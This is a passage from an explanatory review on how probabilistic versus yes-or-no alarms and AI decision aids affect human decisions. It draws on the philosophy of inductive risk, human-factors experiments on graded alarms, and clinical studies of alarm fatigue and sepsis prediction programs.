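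Most of the loss occurs when the person and the aid disagree. Suppose the person's own evidence points mildly against a threat, with a score of 0.5. If the aid reports a threat, the probability of one is 66%, so the person should act. But if the person could see that the aid's score was 1.1, barely above its cut-off of 1, the probability would be only 31%. If the score was 3, it would be 95%. With only the verdict, the person acts in both cases, even though acting is probably wrong when the aid's score is 1.1.

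All of this assumes that the person adjusts by the right amount. Bartlett and McCarley also consider a person who settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. That person is right 84% of the time, no more often than without the aid. Experiments can test whether people use the extra detail in a graded report well enough to benefit.

### Who should choose the threshold?

Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether an adviser should decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid this decision. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than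 that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question this way.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. In his example, tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so if a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, one of them gets the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard would deny the monkey a vaccine that is safe enough for it. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist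 should give both of them the same probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

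Rudner's objection is a practical problem for an AI adviser. Someone has to decide whether the program's probabilities are good enough to display, and the standard should be higher if a wrong "90%" could start a war than if it could waste a guard's time.

Later philosophers found value judgments even earlier in the process. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists risk harmful mistakes when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance makes a harmless chemical less likely to look dangerous, but a dangerous one more likely to look harmless. Officials who see only the final result can't take these choices into account. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also acknowledged that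 "social values are implicit in many choices" in climate science (quoted in Majszak 2025).

The designers of a gun detector make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to label realistic replicas as guns in the training data. Their decision changes the probability that a school sees, and the school may never learn that they made it.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion without assuming that advisers must accept or reject a hypothesis outright. She also completes his argument about probabilities by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. The form of a report matters in a warning system, whose designers may have only a vague idea of how likely an attack is after a certain reading but still have to choose whether the screen shows "1%", "possible attack" or nothing.

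Douglas and Steele make a good case that reporting a probability doesn't free an adviser from value judgments. But this doesn't defeat Jeffrey's point about the vaccine. The designer of a missile sensor can't avoid deciding how to classify unusual infrared readings, but a country's government should decide the much larger question of how much risk of a mistaken nuclear strike to accept. If the system reports only verdicts, part of that decision is hidden in a software setting.

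### The case for verdicts

To act on a probability, users have to remember the right threshold for each possible action, know whether the number already takes the base rate into account, and combine it with whatever else they have seen. An officer with a few minutes to respond may not have time for this. With a verdict, the system has already compared the probability with a threshold its designers chose in advance, so the officer can spend the time checking the evidence.

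People may also get some of these comparisons wrong where a computer would not. The invented threshold for a nuclear strike was 99.9%. A probability of 99% falls well short of this, since it carries ten times the risk of starting a war by mistake, but a frightened person could easily read both numbers as "almost certain".

A yes-or-no verdict also lets officials set the threshold calmly. They can spend months discussing it, test it on past data and ask for outside criticism, none of which is possible during an alert. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended something similar for experiments. As Jeffrey explains it, the experimenter chooses a rule for every possible result before seeing the data.

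A rule fixed in advance is also harder to bend. Fisheries scientists rarely report the uncertainty around their estimates because they worry that officials under pressure would choose from the high end of the range every year, which would lead to overfishing. Similarly, a leader who already wants to strike could use a probability of 60% to justify doing so.

Verdicts also treat similar cases alike. The doctors in the blood-thinner survey gave thresholds that conflicted even with their own other answers, so if each doctor decided, two patients with the same risk could be treated differently. Whether consistency should come first is disputed. According to Elabbar, philosophers disagree about whether bodies that assess science for governments should keep a fixed high standard of evidence or vary it with the stakes, because each policy promotes different political virtues.

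Finally, verdicts can make it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. If officials have approved a cut-off in writing, investigators can ask who chose it and why. If an officer instead acts on a probability of 70% and it turns out badly, the designer can blame the officer's judgment while the officer blames the number. But this advantage disappears if the cut-off is a default that a vendor chose and nobody else reviewed.

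All these benefits depend on a good cut-off. Richardson warns that an arbitrary one can greatly reduce a forecast's value, and a system that applies a bad cut-off consistently repeats the same mistake. Most of the benefits come from agreeing on a rule in advance, which doesn't require hiding the probability. A display could show "1%: check the radar, do not disperse aircraft", using thresholds officials had already approved. An ideal user would lose nothing from the added advice, but trials of such displays matter because real users might follow the advice without thinking or be distracted by the number.

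### What calibration can't guarantee

Even perfect calibration, which the case for probabilities usually assumes, may not be enough for good decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez studied users who combine an AI's probability with their own level of suspicion. They call such a user rational if a higher probability or a stronger suspicion never makes the user less willing to act. They proved that in some situations no rational user can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's suspicions are informative.

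An invented example with 400 alerts of four kinds shows how this can happen. The table gives the number of real threats among the 100 alerts of each kind.

| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer is not suspicious | 10 | 75 |
| Officer is suspicious | 70 | 45 |

The AI is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 alerts it rates at 40% are real, as are 120 of the 200 it rates at 60%. The officer's suspicion is also informative, since 115 of the 200 alerts the officer finds suspicious are real, compared with 85 of the other 200. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should act whenever more than half of the alerts with the same AI probability and the same judgment from the officer are real. A suspicious officer should therefore act if the AI gives 40% but not if it gives 60%. This rule would cause 110 mistakes, but hardly anyone would think of it. The best a rational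 user can do is act unless the officer is unsuspicious and the AI gives 40%, which causes 120 mistakes.

The problem arises because calibration holds only on average. Among the alerts at 40%, the AI's probability is much too high for those the officer finds harmless and much too low for those they find suspicious, and the two errors cancel out. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, since an ideal user would know the table and follow the strange rule. It also isn't an argument for verdicts, because a verdict with a cut-off of 50% would divide the alerts into the same two columns and leave the officer with the same problem.

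Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. This is a form of *multicalibration*, which means calibration within groups as well as overall. A higher probability from the AI then always means a greater danger, however suspicious the user already is. In data from four tasks, people made better decisions on the tasks where the AI's confidence was closer to multicalibrated, but other differences between the tasks may explain this. The method also requires users to state their own confidence first, and it needs enough past cases at every level of confidence.

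Another limit is that the best report depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss should take calibrated probabilities at face value. Other people care more about avoiding a bad outcome, and would prefer a guarantee that the result will be at least tolerable in, say, 95% of cases. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that the right report for these users is a *prediction set*, a list of possible outcomes that includes the true one at least 95% of the time. The user should then choose the action whose worst outcome on the list is least bad.

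This approach needs great care when the danger is rare. If the chance of an attack after an alarm is 1%, a 95% prediction set may contain only "no attack". A user who relied on that set would not check the radar, although in the earlier example checking was worthwhile even at a probability of 0.01%. The guarantee limits how often the result is worse than promised, but not how much worse. Raising the 95% to 99.9% would generally put "attack" back in the set, but the set would then look the same whether the chance of an attack was 1% or 98%.

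For a yes-or-no question, a useful prediction set can contain "attack", "no attack" or both. It is therefore a graded alarm with three levels, and the middle level means the evidence rules out neither possibility.

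## Do people detect threats better with graded alarms than with binary ones?

A graded alarm conveys some of the detail that a binary, yes-or-no alarm leaves out, but users have to notice the extra levels, remember what they mean and weigh them against whatever else they can see. Psychologists have compared the two kinds of alarm since the 1980s, with conflicting results. Graded alarms have helped most clearly when people had only the alarm to go on. When people could also see the raw data, the extra levels often made no difference and sometimes hindered them.

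### Compliance and reliance

In a typical experiment, a participant has a main task that needs constant attention, such as using a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on a target. They also watch for problems in another part of the screen, with the help of an alarm that the experimenters have programmed to make mistakes. The experimenters include the main task because alarms are supposed to free people to do something else. They compare how many problems people catch with each kind of alarm, how often people respond when there is no problem, and how well they do the main task.

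*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means leaving things alone while it is silent. A guard who runs to every alarm but keeps checking the cameras in between has high compliance and low reliance. Meyer, who introduced the distinction, argued that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. If so, a lower cut-off should make people slower to respond to alarms but more willing to trust silence. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that some experiments support this, but that in others false alarms reduced reliance as well.

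An ideal user with no other evidence would respond to every alarm or to none, depending on whether the share of real ones is above the action threshold. Most people don't do this. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues where participants could not check whether an alarm was real, most people ignored many alarms but responded to others when half or fewer were real. One common habit is *probability matching*, responding to about the same share of alarms as are real. If 80% of alarms are real, someone who responds to a random 80% of them makes the right choice only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who responds to them all.

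A graded alarm could make this habit less harmful. Someone who matches their responses to each level will answer nearly all of the likely alarms and few of the unlikely ones.

### Evidence for graded alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz ran an early test in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display contained a signal. When the tracking was difficult, participants made better judgments with a four-level alarm than with a binary one, though the type of alarm made no difference to their tracking. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that graded alarms need not demand more attention.

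The most detailed evidence comes from *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, which used a simulated chemical plant at the Technische Universität Berlin. In the study, 44 students calculated orders for chemicals while an automatic system checked finished containers, about six a minute. After an alert, the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not inspect it. Of the 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Every version of the system had the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.7) and raised 68 alerts, but the versions used one, two or three colors for them. Counting green, which meant no problem, the systems had two, three or four levels.

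| Alarm | Color | Alerts | Share that were real | Alerts students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-level | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-level | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-level | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest mistakes with the four-level alarm and the most with the binary one. Calculated from the table, the number of wrong responses to alerts was about 35 with the binary alarm, 22 with the three-level alarm and 18 with the four-level alarm. An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in the same simulated plant had a similar result. People responded to about 70% of binary alarms, but with a three-level alarm they responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones.

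Students clearly made fewer unnecessary repairs with the graded alarm, but the number of faulty containers they failed to repair did not differ significantly between the alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues consider this a limitation, because misses are usually the more dangerous mistake. In a nuclear warning system, though, reducing unnecessary responses would be very valuable.

The comparison was also rather unfair to the binary alarm. Students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so they should have made a repair only when a fault was more than 50% likely. Only 43% of the binary alarms were real, so an ideal user would have ignored them all. The cut-off was far too low for the decision students had to make, and the graded alarms let them avoid this problem by responding to only the stronger warnings.

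Graded alarms also helped people in other experiments. In *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015), 48 people made more correct decisions with four or five alarm levels than with three, though five levels were not significantly better than four. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008), 40 students steered, managed fuel and watched for engine trouble during two simulated 20-minute flights. When an engine alarm sounded, they could ignore it or open a display with more information. Graded alarms made these choices more accurate, especially when only 10% of the alarms were real. This suggests that the extra levels are most useful when most alarms are false, as they are in nearly all real warning systems.

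### Moving the cut-off instead

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students whose alarm had four levels responded to most red and amber alerts and almost never to yellow ones. The students may have been treating the four levels as two. If so, a binary alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases should work just as well. It would have sounded 34 times in that experiment, and 68% of those alarms would have been real.

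Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared three-level and four-level alarms with two binary alarms, one with a low cut-off and one with a high cut-off. The four-level alarm and the high cut-off alarm both helped people tell real problems from harmless cases better than the low cut-off alarm did, but the three-level alarm did not. People also missed the fewest problems with the high cut-off alarm, even though it failed to sound for more real problems than any of the others.

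The earlier experiment shows how this can happen. The low cut-off caught 29 of the 30 faulty containers, but students ignored so many alarms that they would have left about 14 faults unrepaired. A binary alarm for the red and amber cases would have caught only 23, so someone who trusted it enough to respond every time would have missed seven.

This is the strongest evidence against adding alarm levels when users have only one decision, because it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of graded alarms comes from a better cut-off. But the students could only repair a container or leave it alone. Moving a single cut-off would not be enough for a government with several possible responses to a missile warning, because each response has its own cut-off.

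### Experiments that found no benefit

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reported two experiments with twelve student pilots each. The pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching a small map of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half of them were on course to come too close. The binary alarm turned the edge of the map red or played a voice repeating "conflict". The three-level alarm added an amber border or the word "traffic" for cases near the limit.

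In the first experiment, the binary alarm was right about 75% of the time. Pilots were no better at spotting conflicts with a three-level alarm than with the binary one, and their steering errors were about 7% larger. They responded faster with the three-level alarm when steering was easy but slower when it was hard. In the second experiment, the alarms had a lower cut-off and gave about four false alarms for every miss. The third level again had no general benefit, and it made pilots less accurate when steering was hard.

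The cut-off seemed to matter much more than the number of levels. Pilots with the lower cut-off had a d′ of 3.4 for detecting conflicts, compared with 1.9 for the other group, and they steered better. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the difference, and both groups were small. The result doesn't contradict the Berlin finding that a stricter alarm worked better, because even with the lower cut-off, about 70% of the pilots' alarms were real, compared with 43% in the chemical plant. Colcombe's dissertation, which includes four experiments with similar displays, found that more false alarms made steering and memory worse, and that adding a third level did not correct this.

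Bartlett and McCarley removed the main task. In three experiments with 113 people, participants judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. A computer aid gave its judgment beforehand, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14".

Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid's answer every time. The numbers didn't help. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with numbers, and by 0.55 in the one without them.

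### How people combine their judgment with an aid's

To find out which strategy participants were using, Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ that each of seven strategies would have produced. The table compares these values with the participants' actual results, combining all three experiments. It describes the task as if orange were the threat.

| Strategy | d′ compared with the actual participants |
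|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 0.54 lower |
| Toss a coin when you and the aid disagree | 0.27 lower |
| Follow the aid a random 93% of the time | 0.11 higher |
| Always follow whichever of you is more accurate | 0.29 higher |
| Report a threat if either of you detects one | 0.46 higher |
| Adjust your own cut-off ideally after the aid's verdict | 0.69 higher |
| Give your evidence and the aid's equal weight | 0.92 higher |
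| Combine all the evidence ideally | 1.00 higher |

Participants did somewhat better than a coin toss and about as well as someone using probability matching. But they probably weren't using either strategy, because neither predicts how strongly the aid's verdict influenced their answers.

Two other explanations fit the data about equally well. Participants may have deferred to the aid at random, some almost always and others almost never. Or they may have adjusted their own cut-offs in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley lean toward the second explanation because it assumes people behaved similarly, and because earlier experiments found the same reluctance to move a cut-off. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing whether people overrule an aid more often when their own evidence is strong, since a person who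 defers at random would overrule it just as often when the evidence is weak.

The table also shows that the numbers could have helped only to a limited extent, because ideal use of all the evidence would have beaten ideal use of the bare verdicts by 0.31. Participants fell 0.69 short of ideal use of the verdicts alone, so most of their loss came from using the verdicts badly.

The numbers were also hard to interpret. If blue and orange images were equally common, "Orange 2.14" meant a 99.8% chance of orange, and "Orange 0.20" meant only about 65%. Participants knew that higher numbers were more reliable, but not by how much. This may be why they ignored the numbers, though a follow-up experiment makes that explanation less likely. In that experiment, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) compared likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, and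 words combined with a visual display. People used the aid about equally badly with all of them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also found that showing an aid's confidence to people choosing between uncrewed vehicles did not make them more accurate.

### Why the results differ

Graded alarms may help when the detector is mediocre but not when it is very good. In 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* tested this in simulated subway baggage checks, in which 30% of the images contained a target. Participants worked with an AI that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time and gave either a binary alarm or a four-level one. With binary alarms, people's sensitivity (d′) rose steadily as the AI improved. With graded alarms, it rose between 70% and 80% but fell at 90%. The proposed explanation is that vague messages such as "possible-safe" only complicate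 the decision when the AI is nearly always right.

This would fit Bartlett and McCarley's results with a 93%-reliable aid, but the evidence is weak because only 18 of the 21 participants provided usable data, six at each level of reliability. A few unusually good or bad screeners in one group could have produced the drop at 90%.

Access to the raw data explains more of the pattern. In the Berlin experiments that favored graded alarms, the color was the only evidence about a container, so people who weren't shown the alarm's level had no other information to use. The pilots could look at the map, and the people judging dots could look at the image. Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other information, even if checking took extra effort, which leaves less for a graded alarm to improve. When Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made such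 checks more burdensome in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, graded alarms still had no advantage over binary ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether graded alarms help busy users by showing them which alarms can wait. When their main task was hard, Sorkin's participants did better with a graded alarm, but the pilots did worse. The extra level also had a different meaning in the cockpit experiments, where amber marked the aircraft that were hardest to judge. It therefore prompted pilots to study the map when they had the least attention to spare.

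Training may matter too. The students in the four-level Berlin experiment practiced on 100 containers, heard a sound after every mistake, and then learned what share of each color's alerts was real. The pilots had nine minutes of practice and knew only that the alarm could make mistakes. Testing the same graded alarm with and without such training would be worthwhile, because it would be easy to give to a system's operators.

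### Frequent threats and small stakes

Most of these experiments used university students, and their mistakes cost very little. In the Berlin study of three- and four-level alarms, a wrong decision cost four euro cents. Threats were also common. About half of the aircraft were in conflict, 30% of the containers were faulty, and even the rarest engine malfunctions accounted for 10% of alarms.

These differences affect what an alarm level means. A red alert in the chemical plant was real 88% of the time, but only because so many containers were faulty. If faults had been as rare as the attacks in the missile example, at 1 in 100,000, the same red alert would have been real about one time in 6,000. A label such as "near-certain" would then be badly wrong. Users couldn't discover this from a practice session, because they would probably never see a real threat.

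People also miss targets far more often when targets are rare, according to earlier findings cited by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017). In their study of mammogram searches with computer prompts, people were more likely to misidentify a mass if it fell outside the area the computer had marked. Extra alarm levels can't prevent such mistakes if the detector gives the threat its lowest level, because the user gets no warning, just as when a binary alarm stays silent.

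## How do repeated false alarms change what clinicians do?

Hospital staff work with unreliable alarms every day for years, whereas most laboratory volunteers work with them for an hour or two. Clinicians leave many of these alarms unanswered. Researchers call this *alarm fatigue*, meaning slower, weaker or absent responses after many alarms that needed no action. Clinicians often have good reason to ignore an alarm, although the name suggests that they are making mistakes because they are tired.

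### Accurate alarms that need no response

Bedside monitors in intensive care track a patient's heart rate, breathing and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves a set range. A Polish study, *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, cites estimates that a nurse responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift, and that only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to treatment or another clinical response. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in older studies, and up to 94% in recent research summaries.

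Most of these alarms are technically correct. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% were false. A valid alarm may signal a real drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds, leaving the nurse with nothing to do. BioWatch had a similar problem when its tests correctly found bacterial DNA but nobody had released any germs.

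### Overriding a drug warning

Many hospitals also use software that checks each new prescription against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If it finds a conflict, it displays a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. In a 2020 review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Experts who examined the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate across studies. The share judged appropriate was never below 63% for allergy warnings, but it ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether doctors are ignoring real dangers.

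The older study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug-interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted only 40% of them, although the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode warnings most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

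The second study, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 warnings, and only 29% of the 289 overrides the researchers checked were appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers wrongly overrode more than half of the warnings.

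Doctors who override a warning don't always ignore it. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. In 33% of cases the doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27% that they would adjust the dose as recommended. They may not always have followed through, but a record with only two categories, "accepted" and "overridden", doesn't distinguish doctors who take precautions from those who do nothing.

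### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released a program to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 38,455 hospitalizations in which the program caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

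The program had also learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. According to a 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, its reported success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. It fell to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. An alarm that reflects a doctor's existing suspicion is not independent evidence, and a doctor who treats it as a second opinion will become too confident.

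Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction program in 2022, and by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. The program gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score reaches the hospital's chosen cut-off. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The four health systems had each adjusted the program to their own past patients. At all four, it was better than the first version at telling visits with sepsis from those without, with an AUC between 82% and 92%. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the cut-off at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

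| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged visits that were real | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores followed by sepsis within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

At MetroHealth, in Cleveland, the program flagged only 4% of visits without sepsis, but sepsis was so rare there that four out of five flagged visits were false alarms. The 60% hit rate is also somewhat overstated because the study followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the program would have caught only about 42% of the total.

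The first row of the table shows a problem with using one cut-off everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), Epic recommends a cut-off of 25 for initial testing. At 25, the program would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites, where it would also raise more false alarms than the table shows. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory, in Atlanta, would have to relearn what a score of 30 means. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the score is not a probability, but each of these sites had more than 1,300 sepsis cases it could have used to convert the score into one.

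### Two ways to count the same alarms

The last two rows of the table describe the same program with the same cut-offs, but the share of correct alarms is about 20% in one and 2% in the other. The higher figures count each visit once, and a flagged visit is correct if the patient develops sepsis any time later in the stay. The lower figures count every 15-minute score separately, and a high score is correct only if sepsis begins within four hours.

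Suppose a patient's score passes the cut-off 30 hours before sepsis begins and stays high. This is one correct alarm if alarms are counted by visit, but 104 false alarms followed by 16 correct ones if they are counted by score. A patient whose score stays high for two days without sepsis adds one false alarm to the count by visit and 192 to the count by score.

Wong and colleagues also combined the two methods by counting every score separately but accepting sepsis at any later point in the stay. The share of correct alarms was then 13% to 26%, the same range as when they counted by visit, although at Emory it dropped from 25% to 14%. With a 12-hour limit, the share was 3% to 5%, so the short time limit accounts for most of the difference between the two methods.

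Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap in 31,951 hospitalizations around Boston. There were six false alarms for every real one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they counted by prediction with a limit of eight hours. They argue that counting by patient favors the program. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the highest score from the eight hours before onset and discards any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically went home after less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

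The right count depends on what staff do after an alert. If they put the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting by visit makes sense. If a nurse has to come immediately, the four-hour figures are closer to the nurse's experience. By those figures, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

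The most encouraging results come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis program developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital visits, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to fast or slow responses. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rated it at serious risk of bias because clinicians may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on shifts with more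 staff. Responding faster to sicker patients would hide a benefit of speed, while responding faster on better-staffed shifts would exaggerate it. Both groups had alerts, so the study also can't show how many patients would have died without the system.

The largest randomized test is SCREEN, a trial on wards in five Saudi hospitals. It used a simple rule instead of machine learning. The software generated an alert if a patient had at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first the alerts were hidden on every ward, and the researchers randomly chose when they would become visible on each one.

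Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* summarizes the results for 60,055 patients. With visible alerts, 3.2% died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% without them, but after statistical adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the two groups came from different periods, and patients with visible alerts were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19 on admission. Adjusting for time was sensible, but the benefit appears only after that adjustment. A physician writing for Sensible Medicine criticized the published article for concluding that screening reduced deaths without discussing the tiny difference in the raw figures.

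SCREEN also found signs of harm. More patients with visible alerts began dialysis or similar treatment (4.5% against 3.6%), and more had an emergency call of the kind used for cardiac arrest (1.0% against 0.6%). Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment, were slightly more common. All three differences remained after adjustment. However, fewer patients with visible alerts acquired drug-resistant bacteria.

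Earlier randomized trials were too small to show whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven of them, with 3,409 sepsis patients. Alerts lowered the odds of death by 16%, but the margin of error ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies of more varied design. *Do Sepsis Alert Systems Work?* (Teeter, 2024) gives the result of that analysis as a 19% lower risk of death, with a margin of error from 9% to 29%.

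The two estimates are close, so the randomized trials don't show that alerts fail. But patients in the alert groups received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average, which is a reason to doubt a large benefit. One Thai trial of a machine-learning alert had better results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients with the alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it.

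### Kidney alerts and the limits of being right

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a useful comparison because they are rarely false in the ordinary sense. The software detects a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and doctors define the condition by the same rise. If these alerts don't help patients, false alarms are probably not the main reason.

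*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The alerts changed what doctors did. Patients saw kidney specialists more often, and a quarter fewer received a type of painkiller that can damage the kidneys. But deaths did not clearly fall, and dialysis was 16% more common. Some of the extra dialysis may have been appropriate, and Chen and colleagues rated this evidence very uncertain.

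*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports higher death rates with alerts in nonteaching hospitals in a 2021 trial. This could be a chance result in one subgroup, but it means hospitals can't assume that an accurate alert is harmless. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes an earlier trial in which software paged a clinician and a pharmacist with a link to treatment guidelines. These pages made no difference to how doctors managed the condition.

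Advice may make these alerts more useful. Chen and colleagues found that the risk of the injury getting worse was 9% lower with alerts than without them across all the studies, and 15% lower in the studies where alerts came with specific treatment recommendations. This comparison between studies is weaker evidence than a trial of the same alert with and without advice.

### Why clinicians stop responding

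One explanation for alarm fatigue is that false alarms destroy trust. An American Medical Association article credits the high response to TREWS to clinicians' growing trust in its alerts. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's model in 2023. But TREWS also involved nurses and doctors in its design from the start. SCREEN's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required a nurse and a doctor to acknowledge each alert, and nurses did so for 73% of the patients who triggered one. A hospital's rules can therefore produce a fairly high response rate whether or not staff trust the alarm.

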